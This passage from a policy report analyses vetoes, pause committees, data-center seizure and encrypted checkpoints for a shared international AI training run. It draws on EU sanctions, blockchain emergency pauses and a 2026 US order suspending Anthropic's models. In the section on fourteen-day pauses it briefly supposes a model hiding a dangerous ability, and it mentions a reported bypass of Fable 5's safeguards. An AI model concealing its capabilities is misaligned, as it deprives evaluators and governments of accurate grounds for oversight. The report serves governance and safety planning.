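The economic case has some substance, because the war raised European energy prices and public spending. But the new ban mostly repeated a freeze that had been in place as a foreign policy sanction since 2022, and only the risk that one member would end that freeze had changed.

### Why Belgium's consent mattered beyond its vote

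Most of the frozen assets are held at Euroclear, a securities depository in Belgium, so Belgium is the host in the sense used for data centers. Belgium voted for the indefinite freeze but opposed using the assets for a loan. Belga News Agency's *Belgium votes for European emergency law, but continues to oppose Euroclear loan* describes a statement in which Belgium, Italy, Bulgaria and Malta said their approval of the freeze did not commit them to the loan and asked the EU to keep looking for alternatives with "predictable parameters and fewer risks".

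Belgium had reasons for both positions. Ukrinform's *EU backs indefinite freeze of Russian assets* reported that if the EU made the loan and the sanctions were later lifted, Belgium might have to repay Moscow hundreds of billions of euros. An indefinite freeze made that less likely, but Russia could still sue. The regulation prevents Russia from enforcing such claims inside the EU, but it cannot protect any property Euroclear has in Russia. The Russian central bank began legal action against Euroclear the same month.

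The other members could reach a qualified majority without Belgium. But the loan would have required Euroclear to hand over cash, and would have left Belgium exposed if Russia later won the money back. The freeze was easier to impose because Euroclear only had to leave the assets where they were.

Ratopati's *EU bans transfer of Russian central bank assets back to Russia* described Belgium as the main holdout when leaders failed to agree on the loan in October. In December the EU instead decided to lend Ukraine €90 billion backed by its common budget. The Russian assets stayed frozen at Euroclear.

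Partners in a training run could likewise outvote the country that hosts the data center, but to continue training they would still need it to supply electricity and let engineers in. They would need less cooperation from the host to keep the chips switched off.

### The court cases and the position in 2026

Hungary asked the EU's courts to annul the regulation, in a case recorded in the Austrian Parliament's *Case before the General Court of the European Union Case C-186/26* (2026). The Russian central bank challenged it separately, according to Global Sanctions' *Russian Central Bank begins EU Court challenge to regulation freezing its assets* (2026). Neither case appears to have produced a ruling by early December 2026.

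The change of legal basis let the majority avoid Hungary's veto, but it may also make it easier for the courts to hear these challenges. The courts generally have no jurisdiction over foreign policy, which is why the General Court dismissed Hungary's suit over the committee vote in September 2026. That limit does not protect a measure that the Council describes as economic. If the courts annulled the regulation, the older freeze under the sanctions would presumably still apply, but it would lapse at the next renewal unless all 27 members agreed to extend it.

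Hungary also has a new government, since Orbán lost the April 2026 election. The Russian news agency Prime (2026) reported that in October the new government withdrew two other suits, over the use of profits from the assets for military aid to Ukraine. Those suits did not concern the December regulation.

The trade restrictions and the list of named people still need unanimous renewal. In June 2026 the members extended the economic sanctions for twelve months instead of six, until 31 July 2027. Ukrainska Pravda's *EU leaders agree to extend sanctions against Russia for longer period* (2026) attributed the change to Orbán's defeat and noted that the six-month deadlines had given governments room to negotiate. The longer term halves the number of deadlines for these sanctions, but a government that changes its mind may have to wait up to a year to end them. All 27 members had to agree to the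 longer term, and any of them could insist on a shorter one in 2027.

### How long a veto over renewal lasts

The other members put up with Hungary's veto over the central bank's assets for more than three years. When the proposed loan meant that a single refusal could do much more damage, the majority ended the veto by finding another legal way to keep the assets frozen. Partners in a training run would have a strong reason to look for a way around a veto from the start, because idle chips are so expensive.

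Suppose five countries must all renew a permit for a training run and one refuses. If the permit exists only as a clause in a treaty, the other four can sign a new treaty among themselves and continue the run. If the chips accept only permits and updates signed by all five, the four would also have to break the locks or buy chips outside the agreement. If the fifth country also held an indispensable share of the key to the saved checkpoints, they might have to restart training from the beginning. The veto gives the fifth country bargaining power only to the extent that even the easiest of these alternatives would be hard for the others.

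If a majority gets around a veto to make a temporary measure indefinite, governments may refuse to join the next one. On this view, members accepted common sanctions because renewal required unanimity. Hungary, which is landlocked and depended on Russian gas, could agree to them more easily because nobody could extend them without its consent. By January 2025 it had let through fifteen packages on those terms. A country deciding whether to put its chips under a shared permit would also worry that a majority could get around its veto.

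The members kept cooperating after the Article 122 vote. With Orbán still in office, all 27 renewed the economic sanctions in December 2025, and they extended the list of named people in March 2026, as the EEAS reported. But Hungary had already accepted those measures, so any loss of trust would be more likely to show when the EU next asks its members to sanction a different country.

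## Emergency pause committees in blockchain finance

A small committee can immediately stop some financial programs on blockchains, but the programs restart after a fixed time unless a much larger group votes to keep them stopped. The committee's power is weaker than Hungary's over the EU's sanctions, which Hungary could have ended by refusing once to renew them.

A blockchain is a ledger that many computers maintain together. It can also run programs, called smart contracts, which hold customers' money and follow their code without a company approving each step. A thief who finds a mistake in the code can empty a contract in minutes. Fixing the mistake often requires a vote by the owners of a particular token, who make up a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), and such votes last days. Several DAOs have therefore appointed a few people who can pause the contracts in the meantime.

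*Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (Elem and Talmon, 2026) compares response times in 52 well-documented interventions. Small groups of keyholders typically contained the problem in about 30 minutes, and appointed committees in 60 to 90 minutes. General votes took days or weeks. The average success rate was 54% for committees and 38% for keyholders, but there were only nine committee cases, so the difference may be due to chance.

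### How Lido's GateSeal works

Lido pools customers' ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, and pledges it to help secure the network in return for a reward. Customers who want their ether back request it through a contract called the withdrawal queue. If someone found a flaw in that contract, Lido's DAO, which governs by member vote, could not vote quickly enough to stop a theft, so since 2023 Lido has had a "panic button" called GateSeal that can pause the contract.

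Lido's *Emergency Brakes* describes a committee in which any three of the six members can pause withdrawals for 11 days. The DAO can vote to end the pause early or extend it. If it does neither, withdrawals restart automatically. The committee cannot extend the pause, change the code or access the funds.

Lido's *GateSeal* calls it "utterly reckless" to let a committee control withdrawals without safeguards. Lido has given a reason for each limit:

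- **Three signatures.** Lido wanted to prevent any single person from controlling the button.
- **Eleven days.** The first version, described in *Lido V2 GateSeal Committee*, paused withdrawals for six days. In 2025 the DAO lengthened its votes from three days to five, and *GateSeal Renewal for 2025-2026* set the new pause at twice the voting time plus one day. That leaves time for a second vote if too few people take part in the first.
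- **A maximum of 14 days.** GateSeal's code rules out a longer setting, which limits the damage if a thief steals the committee's keys.
- **One use.** The button stops working once the committee has pressed it, so thieves could not keep renewing the pause.
- **Expiry within a year.** The committee loses its power even if it never uses it. Lido called this an "inconvenience bomb", because the trouble of setting up a new GateSeal would push the DAO to find something better than a committee.

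A GateSeal can be used only once, and one originally covered both the withdrawal queue and a second contract, so pausing either would have left the other without a GateSeal. A later proposal on Goverland, a website for DAO votes, split that GateSeal in two. A custodian with a single pause for several training runs would face the same problem, and an agreement could avoid it by granting one pause per run.

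*Renew GateSeal for the Withdrawal Queue and Validator Exit Bus Oracle* argued that a mistaken pause would do limited harm because it would stop only withdrawals, and only for a limited time. Nobody has tested this, since the committee did not trigger a pause in three years. According to the research firm Four Pillars, the full committee assembled and completed a simulated pause in 25 minutes during a June 2024 drill. The drill is good evidence that the members can be reached, but not that they would recognise a real emergency.

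A fixed pause also gives its opponents a reason to delay. Lido has since added a procedure called Dual Governance, which lets customers hold up the DAO's decisions. During such a dispute, the 11 days might run out before the DAO could act. Lido therefore added a contract, the ResealManager, which can keep withdrawals paused until the DAO ends the pause, but only while the dispute lasts. A training agreement would need something similar, because a government that wanted the run to restart could otherwise prolong the debate until the pause expired.

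In May 2026 Lido's token holders approved a replacement for GateSeals, according to Goverland. Its proposer, the forum user azat_s, explained in *CircuitBreaker* (2026) that renewing every GateSeal each year took too much work. The new committee keeps its power as long as it sends a signed message at least once a year to show that it still functions. According to Lido's *CircuitBreaker*, the committee can still pause each contract only once before the DAO must vote to restore its power over that contract. The pause lasts 21 days, which allows for two five-day votes, a four-day delay under Dual Governance and a week of analysis and preparation. Three years earlier the pause lasted six days, and longer votes account for four of the fifteen days added since.

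### One guardian who can stop deposits

Lido uses a different rule for the ether that customers pay in. Before Lido passes the ether on to the companies that run its computers, four of six guardians must sign to confirm the deposit is safe. But any one guardian can stop all deposits, according to Lido's *DepositSecurityModule*. The stop has no time limit, and only the contract's owner can lift it.

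This is an asymmetric quorum with n = 6, m = 4 and h = 1. The other five guardians cannot override the one who objects, because guardians have no vote on restarting. Lido chose the rule so that one honest guardian could stop the other five if they colluded with a dishonest company to steal deposits.

Lido also proposed slowing deposits, for example to batches of 150 with 25 blocks (about five minutes) between them, to give the honest guardian time to act. A training agreement could give its guardians time by requiring the run to stop at set points for tests. Each Lido guardian's stop order also expires, so no one can save an old order and use it later.

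Lido probably accepts an open-ended stop on deposits because it does little more than delay customers' rewards, whereas a stop on withdrawals keeps them from their own money. Halting a training run falls somewhere in between, since it locks up nobody's savings but costs about $14 million a day, on the earlier estimate for a $21 billion cluster.

### The Balancer theft of November 2025

GateSeal limits both how long a pause can last and how long the power to pause remains available. The second kind of limit failed at Balancer, an exchange where customers trade against shared pools of tokens.

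Balancer at first allowed pauses only in the three months after its second version launched, according to Balancer's *Emergency Pause*. After that, nobody could pause it, so customers would not have to trust its managers. Later pools had a six-month pause window. A pause stopped trading but still let customers withdraw their money.

In 2023 thieves attacked some of Balancer's pools. A proposal the following year, *Payload PR*, argued that Balancer could have prevented all the losses if every affected pool had allowed pausing. It gave the sixth version of one type of pool a four-year pause window, until February 2028. Balancer could not do the same for the fifth version, whose six-month window had already expired. The proposal admitted that the longer window carried a risk that somebody might coerce Balancer into pausing its pools and then removing everyone's right to restart them.

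On 3 November 2025, attackers used a rounding error to take more than $100 million from Balancer pools on nine networks, according to Trail of Bits' *Balancer hack analysis and guidance for the DeFi ecosystem* (2025). ForkLog, summarising Balancer's preliminary report, wrote that the main damage was to the version 5 pools, whose pause windows had expired. Software run by the security company Hypernative automatically paused the version 6 pools, about 20 minutes after the first alert according to Rekt's *Balancer*.

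Balancer's final report, as described in AMBCrypto's *Balancer recovers $45.7M after $121M hack*, gave these figures:

| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Taken from the pools | $121.1 million |
| Protected by pausing sixth-version pools | $19.3 million |
| Protected or recovered by all means, including the pauses | $45.7 million |

AMBCrypto subtracted the last figure from the first and concluded that the attackers still had $75.4 million. But the $19.3 million never left the pools, so only about $26.4 million of the stolen money came back, and the attackers kept about $94.7 million. That nearly matches the $94.8 million theft that Elem and Talmon cited from Balancer's account.

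It is harder to say how much of the loss a longer window would have prevented. A thief can empty a pool in a single transaction, so a pause after 20 minutes would have come too late for some pools. But BlockSec's *In-Depth Analysis* (2025) found that the inability to pause made the loss worse and let copycats repeat the attack. Some older pools stayed exposed for days. Xeonus and 0xDanko, in *[BIP-892] Distribution of Rescued Funds from Balancer v2 November 3rd 2025 Attacks*, reported that Balancer and the security firm Certora moved $4.1 million out of pools that thieves had not yet reached. Their block numbers put the Ethereum rescue about nine days after the first theft there.

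Elem and Talmon recommended that a power to pause expire only after the software passes specific security checks, rather than on a set date. Balancer had some reason to expect code to become safer with age, since its users would find the mistakes. But an AI model usually becomes more capable as training continues, so the danger is likely to grow. Custodians should therefore keep their power to pause at least until the run ends.

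Balancer has also made pausing easier by requiring three of seven signatures from its emergency committee instead of four. Balancer's *Emergency subDAO* attributes the change to the need for speed. The emergency committee of StakeWise, a separate project whose tokens were among those stolen, recovered $20.7 million by cancelling the tokens in the thief's account and issuing new ones. The StakeWise team, by contrast, then asked its members to vote on giving up that power.

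### A disputed halt at Berachain

The same theft led to a much broader halt on Berachain, another blockchain, where an exchange based on Balancer's code had about $12 million of customers' money at risk. The operators of the computers that run Berachain stopped the entire network, including every program unrelated to the exchange. Bankless, a cryptocurrency news outlet, described the emergency steps on some blockchains as going "nuclear".

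According to CertiK's *Balancer Incident Analysis*, someone running a defensive program had intercepted the $12 million and promised to return it. Berachain also blocked that person's account from sending the money anywhere but a recovery address. The halt was therefore useful mainly if the promise was false.

Halting Berachain disrupted the network for everyone else who used it. Elem and Talmon count this disruption as a harm of such halts but do not estimate it for Berachain. Their model treats it as a fixed loss, however long the pause lasts. That assumption may be reasonable for an hour or two on a trading network, but it would be wrong for a training run, where each idle day adds about as much loss as the one before.

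Narrower halts are less disruptive but easier to evade. Sonic, also affected by the theft, froze the suspected attacker's accounts within two hours. The attacker used a signed approval to let another account move the tokens, and Sonic's users lost 78.5% of the money. A pause on a training run would likewise have to cover every site that held a usable checkpoint.

### A fourteen-day pause for any one of five custodians

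Suppose any one of five countries may pause a training run for fourteen days, after which the run resumes automatically unless three of the five vote to extend the pause. The total running time that one determined country can block depends almost entirely on how often it may use this power.

| Pauses allowed to each custodian | Days one custodian could block in a year | Share of the year | Cost at $14 million a day |
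|---|---|---|---|
| One | 14 | 3.8% | $196 million |
| Unlimited, with 30 days of running between them | 125 | 34% | $1.75 billion |
| Unlimited, back to back | 365 | 100% | $5.1 billion |

Unlimited back-to-back 14-day pauses amount to a permanent veto, since 27 of them cover a full year. With one pause each, the five countries together could block at most 70 days without an extension, or 19% of the year.

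With a single-use pause, an honest country that raises a false alarm in February cannot pause again if it finds real danger in September. Lido's DAO can vote to restore a committee's power to pause, and three of the five countries could do the same for a country that had used its pause. But they might refuse if they resented the first pause, so the country most willing to object would be the first to lose that power.

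The agreement would also have to specify who can end a pause early. Lido's voters can, but their votes last five days, so the committee is guaranteed a pause of at least that length. Governments could vote much faster, so the agreement would need to guarantee a minimum length, perhaps the full fourteen days unless the country that called the pause withdraws it.

Extending the pause beyond the fourteenth day takes three votes in favour, so a government that fails to answer helps the run to continue, which it would not do under an expiring permit. If two governments are unreachable, the other three must all agree to keep the run stopped. Even with all five present, the objector has to persuade two of the other four. If each of those four independently has a 60% chance of recognising a real danger in time, as assumed earlier, about 18% of justified pauses would lapse for lack of votes.

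The fixed limit is most harmful when the danger takes longer than fourteen days to establish. BlockSec published a detailed explanation of the Balancer theft two days after it happened, helped by a public record of every stolen token. Evidence that a model is hiding a dangerous ability could take much longer to gather. If it took 60 days, the run would restart on day 15 and continue for the remaining 46 days of the investigation. The first country would already have used its only pause. A second could add fourteen days, but stopping the run for more than 28 days would require a third.

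During those 46 days the model could become more capable, somebody could steal its weights, or its developers could deploy it. A halt on day 60 would not undo any of that. The custodians could reduce the loss by saving an encrypted checkpoint when the pause begins, so that they could discard the later training if the objector proved right. They could also let two countries extend the first pause by a month while an investigation continued, and require three only after that. Lido's formula would not give the right length for either period, because it measures how long people need to vote rather than how long it takes to test a model.

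## What a host that seizes its site could still do

A fourteen-day pause works only if training stops at every data center. A host that decides to break the agreement already has chips, electricity and engineers on its own territory.

Suppose five countries share a training run that takes 100 days with every chip working. One of them, the large host, has 50% of the computing power, and the other four have 12.5% each. After 60 days, the large host sends soldiers into its data center and disconnects the site from the others. If it has a usable checkpoint and working chips, and training speed is proportional to the number of chips, it can finish the remaining 40 days' work in 80 days.

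| Who continues the run | Share of computing power | Days to finish |
|---|---|---|
| All five countries | 100% | 40 |
| The large host and two others | 75% | 53 |
| The large host alone | 50% | 80 |
| The other four together | 50% | 80 |
| One of the small hosts alone | 12.5% | 320 |

The large host has as much computing power as the other four countries combined, so if it seized its site, both sides could finish the run at about the same time. A small host that seized its own site would need more than ten months to finish, while the other four countries could finish in about 46 days. But a host could gain from a seizure without finishing the run, because a model with 60% of its training might already be useful or dangerous.

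### How training continues when a site drops out

In conventional training, all the chips synchronise after every step (a small update of the weights). Losing a site therefore stalls the whole run until engineers reconfigure it. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a method, tested at Google, that avoids this stall. The method divides the chips into groups called learners, each with a full copy of the weights and its own share of the training data. A central program, the syncer, collects the learners' changes, combines them and sends the result back. It synchronises the model in 24 pieces, each once every 24 steps.

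If each country's data center were a learner, the large host would have a complete and nearly current model when it cut the line.

The syncer continues once a minimum number of learners have reported, and in most of the experiments that minimum was one. The learners also continue without waiting for the syncer. Douillard and colleagues call the minimum a quorum. It is the reverse of an asymmetric quorum of custodians, because any one site can continue the run and stopping it requires stopping every site. They chose the rule so that hardware failures would waste less time. But the software cannot distinguish a broken cable from one that a government has cut, so after a seizure, the seized site and the remaining sites could both continue training from almost the same weights.

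The side without the syncer would have to start a new one. That should not be difficult, since the syncer runs on ordinary processors and needs far less computing power than a learner.

The experiments also support the assumption that speed is proportional to computing power. In one test, Douillard and colleagues doubled the number of learners for half of the total computation. Training took 75% as long as it did without the extra learners, as expected if speed is proportional, and the finished model scored about the same. A host that lost its partners' chips partway through training would face a similar change in reverse. However, the test model had only 2 billion weights, and a much larger one might behave differently.

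*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google also used the method to train a model with 12 billion weights across four regions of the United States, over network links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. Training was more than 20 times faster than with conventional synchronisation over the same kind of connection. But one company controlled all the sites, so the experiments did not test keeping out a former partner. They also did not test the permanent loss of half the chips, because in the separate hardware-failure tests the missing chips came back after a delay.

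Keeping a former partner out would require changes to the software. A learner that has been away for a long time rejoins by copying the current weights and optimizer state (the running record that guides later updates) from a healthy learner. After a seizure, the other four countries would need to refuse such requests from the large host, or it could reconnect and copy their later progress.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) assumes that training across distant data centers will lose little efficiency. It calls this assumption pessimistic because governments checking an agreement would then have to monitor small data centers as well as large ones. The same efficiency would help partners who want to continue training without a hostile host.

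### Splitting the weights between sites

A project could instead give each site only part of the model. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026) divides a model's layers into consecutive blocks and gives each participant one block to process. Each participant receives numbers from the previous block, transforms them and passes the results to the next.

An attacker might leave and rejoin under different names until it had collected every block. To prevent this, the system regularly changes how neighbouring blocks fit together. Suppose one block ends with a weight matrix V and the next begins with a weight matrix U. The system generates a random invertible matrix T, replaces V with VT and U with T⁻¹U, and then discards T. The two blocks still work together, because VT multiplied by T⁻¹U equals VU. But a block copied before several such changes no longer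 fits a neighbour copied after them.

In tests on a model with about a billion weights, repairing a set of mismatched blocks took at least 60% of the computing power needed to train the model from scratch. If that figure held for the five countries' model, a large host with mismatched blocks would need 72 days to repair them. With the remaining 80 days of training, it would finish in 152 days, compared with 200 if it started from scratch.

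This protection depends on the attacker having a small fraction of the computing power and most participants being honest. A host with half the chips could hold every block at once, while they all match. Suppose the project runs eight copies of a model, each divided into eight blocks, and assigns the 64 places at random in proportion to computing power. The large host would have a 1 in 256 chance of missing all eight copies of a given block, and so a 97% chance of holding a complete, matching model. A small host would have about a 3% chance.

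The partners could avoid this by choosing which blocks each country processes. For example, the large host could process the first half of the layers in every copy and the other four countries the second half. If the large host then seized its site, it would have only half a model and would have to retrain the missing layers. But the other four would also have only half, so unless they kept a backup of the large host's layers, the seizure would end the run for everyone, as a single refusal can under a five-of-five rule.

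Splitting the weights also makes the model harder to examine. Long and colleagues warned that their design prevents people from inspecting or disabling the weights, which could obstruct safety evaluations and help someone run a harmful service that nobody can take down. A project that used this design would have to run its custodians' evaluations through the shared system. So far, Long and colleagues have only simulated the method on single machines.

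### How each voting rule works against the large host

A stop command has little effect on a host that has seized its site, since the host can block the command or ignore it.

The host could also claim to have stopped training and continue in secret. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) examined how someone might hide training by spreading it over thousands of small sites. It suggested tracking chips, protecting whistleblowers and inspecting suspicious locations. These measures are meant mainly to find undeclared chips, but in the five-country example, everybody knows where the large host's chips are, and inspectors can't get in to see what the chips are running. Harack and colleagues noted that satellites and spies are of limited use for learning what computations a country is running, and the better methods need the country's cooperation.

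An expiring permit makes the host depend on other countries. If a renewal takes m signatures, the host can supply one and needs m − 1 other governments to sign. It also matters how many of the other governments can stop the host's chips by refusing to sign, and whether the host can use the same rule to stop their chips after it has escaped its own chip lock.

| Rule | Accomplices the host needs to keep running | Other countries needed to stop the host | Allies the host needs to halt everyone else |
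|---|---|---|---|
| Three of five must renew | Two | Any three | Two |
| Four of five must renew | Three | Any two | One |
| Five of five must renew | Four | Any one | None |
| Any one of five may send a stop command | None | Any one, if the host obeys | None |

The first three rows assume that the lock works when the host tries to continue training, and that the host has escaped the lock when trying to halt the others.

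How much training the large host could do after a seizure also depends on the length of the permit. With a seven-day permit, it could train for at most a week, which at half speed would complete three and a half of the remaining 40 days' work. If the permit lasted 90 days and the partners had just renewed it, the host could finish the model ten days before it expired, so a refusal to renew would come too late. Aarne and Petrie's example of a three-month ruleset is therefore too long for this case. A permit for a shared run needs to expire well before the largest host could finish alone.

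A higher m makes it harder for the host to find enough accomplices, but only while the chip lock holds. A chip's built-in protections are weaker against someone who physically holds it. If the large host gets around the lock, it can finish in 80 days without anyone's signature, while the other four still need m signatures to run their own chips.

They can do that under a three-of-five rule even if one of them is absent. Under a four-of-five rule, all four must sign. Under a five-of-five rule, the host is in the same position as the approver that has escaped its own lock.

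Some made-up probabilities show how these two risks trade off. Suppose the large host has an independent 20% chance of winning over each of the other four governments, whether it wants them to sign or to refuse.

| Signatures needed to renew | If the lock holds: chance the host finds enough accomplices to continue | If the host has escaped: chance it can halt everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Three of five | 18% | 18% |
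| Four of five | 2.7% | 59% |
| Five of five | 0.16% | 100% |

If the partners considered these two outcomes equally bad, a four-of-five rule would be better than three of five if the host's chance of escaping its lock was below about 27%. Five of five would be best only if that chance was below about 6%. Given Petrie and Aarne's doubts about current enclosures, this calculation favors the symmetric three-of-five rule for today's hardware.

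The answer changes if the partners think the model would be dangerous in anyone's hands. They would then not see halting the other four as a loss, and a higher m would be better whatever the chance of an escape. They might still regret the halt if the large host finished the model and they had nothing comparable to defend themselves with.

Requiring all five signatures has another weakness, even if the host never escapes. If one country loses its only signing key, nobody can renew the permit. If changing the list of signers also takes all five signatures, nobody can replace the lost key, and the run ends for good.

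### Encrypted checkpoints and readable weights

Secret sharing protects stored checkpoints but not the weights the chips are using. Long and colleagues judged that cryptographic methods to keep participants from assembling the weights during training add too much overhead at large scale.

In the system that Douillard and colleagues built, each site holds readable weights in several places. The chips hold the working copy. After every step, the system copies the weights to the memory of the ordinary servers beside the chips, so that training can continue while the syncer collects an update. Each learner also saves regular checkpoints to its own storage. An agreement would have to ensure that every saved copy was encrypted, and that a halt cleared the memory of both the chips and the servers. Since all this equipment is in the host's building, the partners would also need some assurance that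 nobody had made an extra copy during the first 60 days.

The large host therefore gains much more if it seizes the site before the partners stop the run. If it seizes a running site, it gets readable weights and can finish training in 80 days. If the partners first stop the run, clear the memory and leave only encrypted checkpoints, the host needs m − 1 other shares of the key to read them. Without those shares, it has to start again, which takes 200 days, provided its chips will run at all.

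The partners also need to recover without the host. If opening a checkpoint takes four of the five shares, all four partners must supply theirs. If it takes all five, the host can lock the partners out by deleting its own share. The partners might still have readable weights at their own sites, but not if they had obeyed a halt that cleared the memory.

This puts countries that follow the rules at a disadvantage. Suppose the large host calls a halt under a one-of-five rule. Its partners' data centers stop and erase their working copies, but its own site does not carry out the command. If opening a checkpoint takes five shares, the host is the only country with usable weights, and it can finish the model while the others start again.

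### What a low halt threshold adds

A country that hosts little computing power might still be the first to notice a seizure coming. One of its engineers might see that the large host has changed the guards, or that the host's staff have started copying files at night. With a halt threshold of one, that country could stop the run and clear the memory before soldiers arrived. In the example, an early halt would raise the time the host needs from 80 days to 200.

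If a halt took three votes, the witness would first have to convince two other governments, and the large host might learn of the discussion and act sooner. American officers guarding nuclear weapons in allied countries faced a similar choice between acting on weak evidence and waiting until they could no longer act.

Warnings of this kind would often be wrong. On the earlier estimate for a $21 billion cluster, a week-long false halt would cost about $98 million. The short pauses discussed earlier, which need more votes to extend, would cost less. They would still clear the memory if the pause mechanism did so automatically and the large host's equipment carried out its commands. Clearing the memory would also prevent inspectors from examining the weights during the pause, unless they could open an encrypted checkpoint.

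A low halt threshold also helps when the host needs a new permit each time the old one expires. Under a four-of-five rule, two countries can deny the host its next permit even if the other two object. This could be decisive if the large host had promised some of its partners a share of the finished model. But a witness can't use the permit system to act before the current permit expires.

The large host could also exploit a low threshold for halting. It might call a halt just before seizing its site, citing a safety concern, so that its partners' chips would be idle when it broke away. If any four countries can resume training, the others lose only the time it takes to recognise the trick and sign. The agreement could shorten that delay by suspending the vote of any country that blocks inspectors from its site, though the partners would need to agree on what counted as blocking.

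### A government order that stopped a model worldwide

A host may not need soldiers. In June 2026, as mentioned earlier, the American government alone cut off access to AI models by issuing a legal directive to a company.

Anthropic received the US government's order at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. It took effect immediately, according to the company's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), and Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone. ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026), an Associated Press report published that evening, called the controls the government's most significant step so far to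 restrict access to the most advanced models.

The letter gave no details of the security concern, but Anthropic understood that it involved a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. The company had reviewed a demonstration and argued that it exposed only minor, previously known software flaws, which other public models could also find. Anthropic said governments should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a transparent process set out in law. Perez noted that the government never published the directive or stated its legal basis, so outsiders cannot properly check either side's account.

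The government lifted the controls on Fable 5 after 18 days, having already let some approved organizations use Mythos 5 again, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026).

European governments had worried about such an order for some time. Nolan (2026), in *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, described it as the first time Washington had effectively used its "kill switch" over foreign access to American AI. The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) called it a significant step towards making such cut-offs normal. Chavez (2026), in *The Kill Switch and the Long Arm*, argued that Washington cannot promise its allies never to cut them off, but could set clear rules for when it would.

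The order applied to the use of finished models, and a training run might have different legal protections. But a similar order could achieve much of what a seizure would. If the large host barred foreign nationals from its data center and computer systems, its partners' engineers, inspectors and key holders would have to leave. The local staff could continue the run without them, and the host could say it was only enforcing its security laws. An agreement that forbids armed seizure would not necessarily forbid this, so the agreement should count excluding partners' staff as a seizure.

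An order can also affect people the government did not name, as when Anthropic's response left Americans without access too. In a shared run, a host that tried to exclude its partners might similarly stop its own work if the system could not run without their accounts or keys. Project designers could create this dependence deliberately, but it would give each partner another way to halt the run.

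The company complied with the directive within hours, though it disagreed. Forcing a company to continue a training run would be harder, because the government would need engineers to keep the chips working for 80 days.

### Whether jurisdiction amounts to control

A data center can be subject to more than one government's orders. The country where it stands can claim authority over what happens on its territory, and the operator's home country can claim authority over the operator, even abroad.

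*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) collected public information on 775 existing and planned data center projects outside the United States. American companies operated 18% of the projects, but these accounted for 48% of total investment. Among projects described as having AI uses, the American share of investment was 56%.

Richardson and colleagues used investment as a rough measure of computing power. An earlier estimate put 54% of the world's computing capacity in the United States. They added 48% of the remaining 46% and estimated that the US government might claim jurisdiction over about 76% of the total. The true figure could be quite different, because they could not identify an operator for 36% of the investment and had little information about China.

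In the five-country example, suppose the United States is the large host and American companies operate 56% of the computing power in the other four countries. The United States would have half the chips on its own soil and a possible legal claim over 78% of the total. It could order those companies to stop work abroad, regardless of the voting rule. Its partners would be left with 22% of the computing power and would need about 182 days to finish.

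Richardson and colleagues stressed that claiming jurisdiction over a data center does not necessarily give a government control of it. Control also depends on the government's power to enforce its orders, the company's cooperation and any agreements between the countries involved. In the Anthropic case, the US government gave an order to a US-based company. If it ordered an American company to shut down a data center in Germany, and Germany ordered the company to keep it running, German police could enter the building and the US government could punish the company at home. The local staff might have to decide which government to obey.

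The same conflict could restrain a host that wanted to seize its site. If a foreign company operated the large host's data center, that company's government could order it to withdraw its engineers and stop providing software updates. The host would still have the building and the chips, but might lose several weeks finding people who could run them. A host that prepared in advance could hire some of the staff or train its own, so the withdrawal would delay a host but not reliably stop it.

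Partners choosing an operator therefore have to consider which government it answers to. The large host could most easily command a company from its own country, while a company from one of the small hosts would give that country some influence over a site it could not defend. Most of the obvious candidates are American, so if the United States were the large host, the partners might have to accept a less experienced operator to keep one government from having authority over both the site and the company running it.
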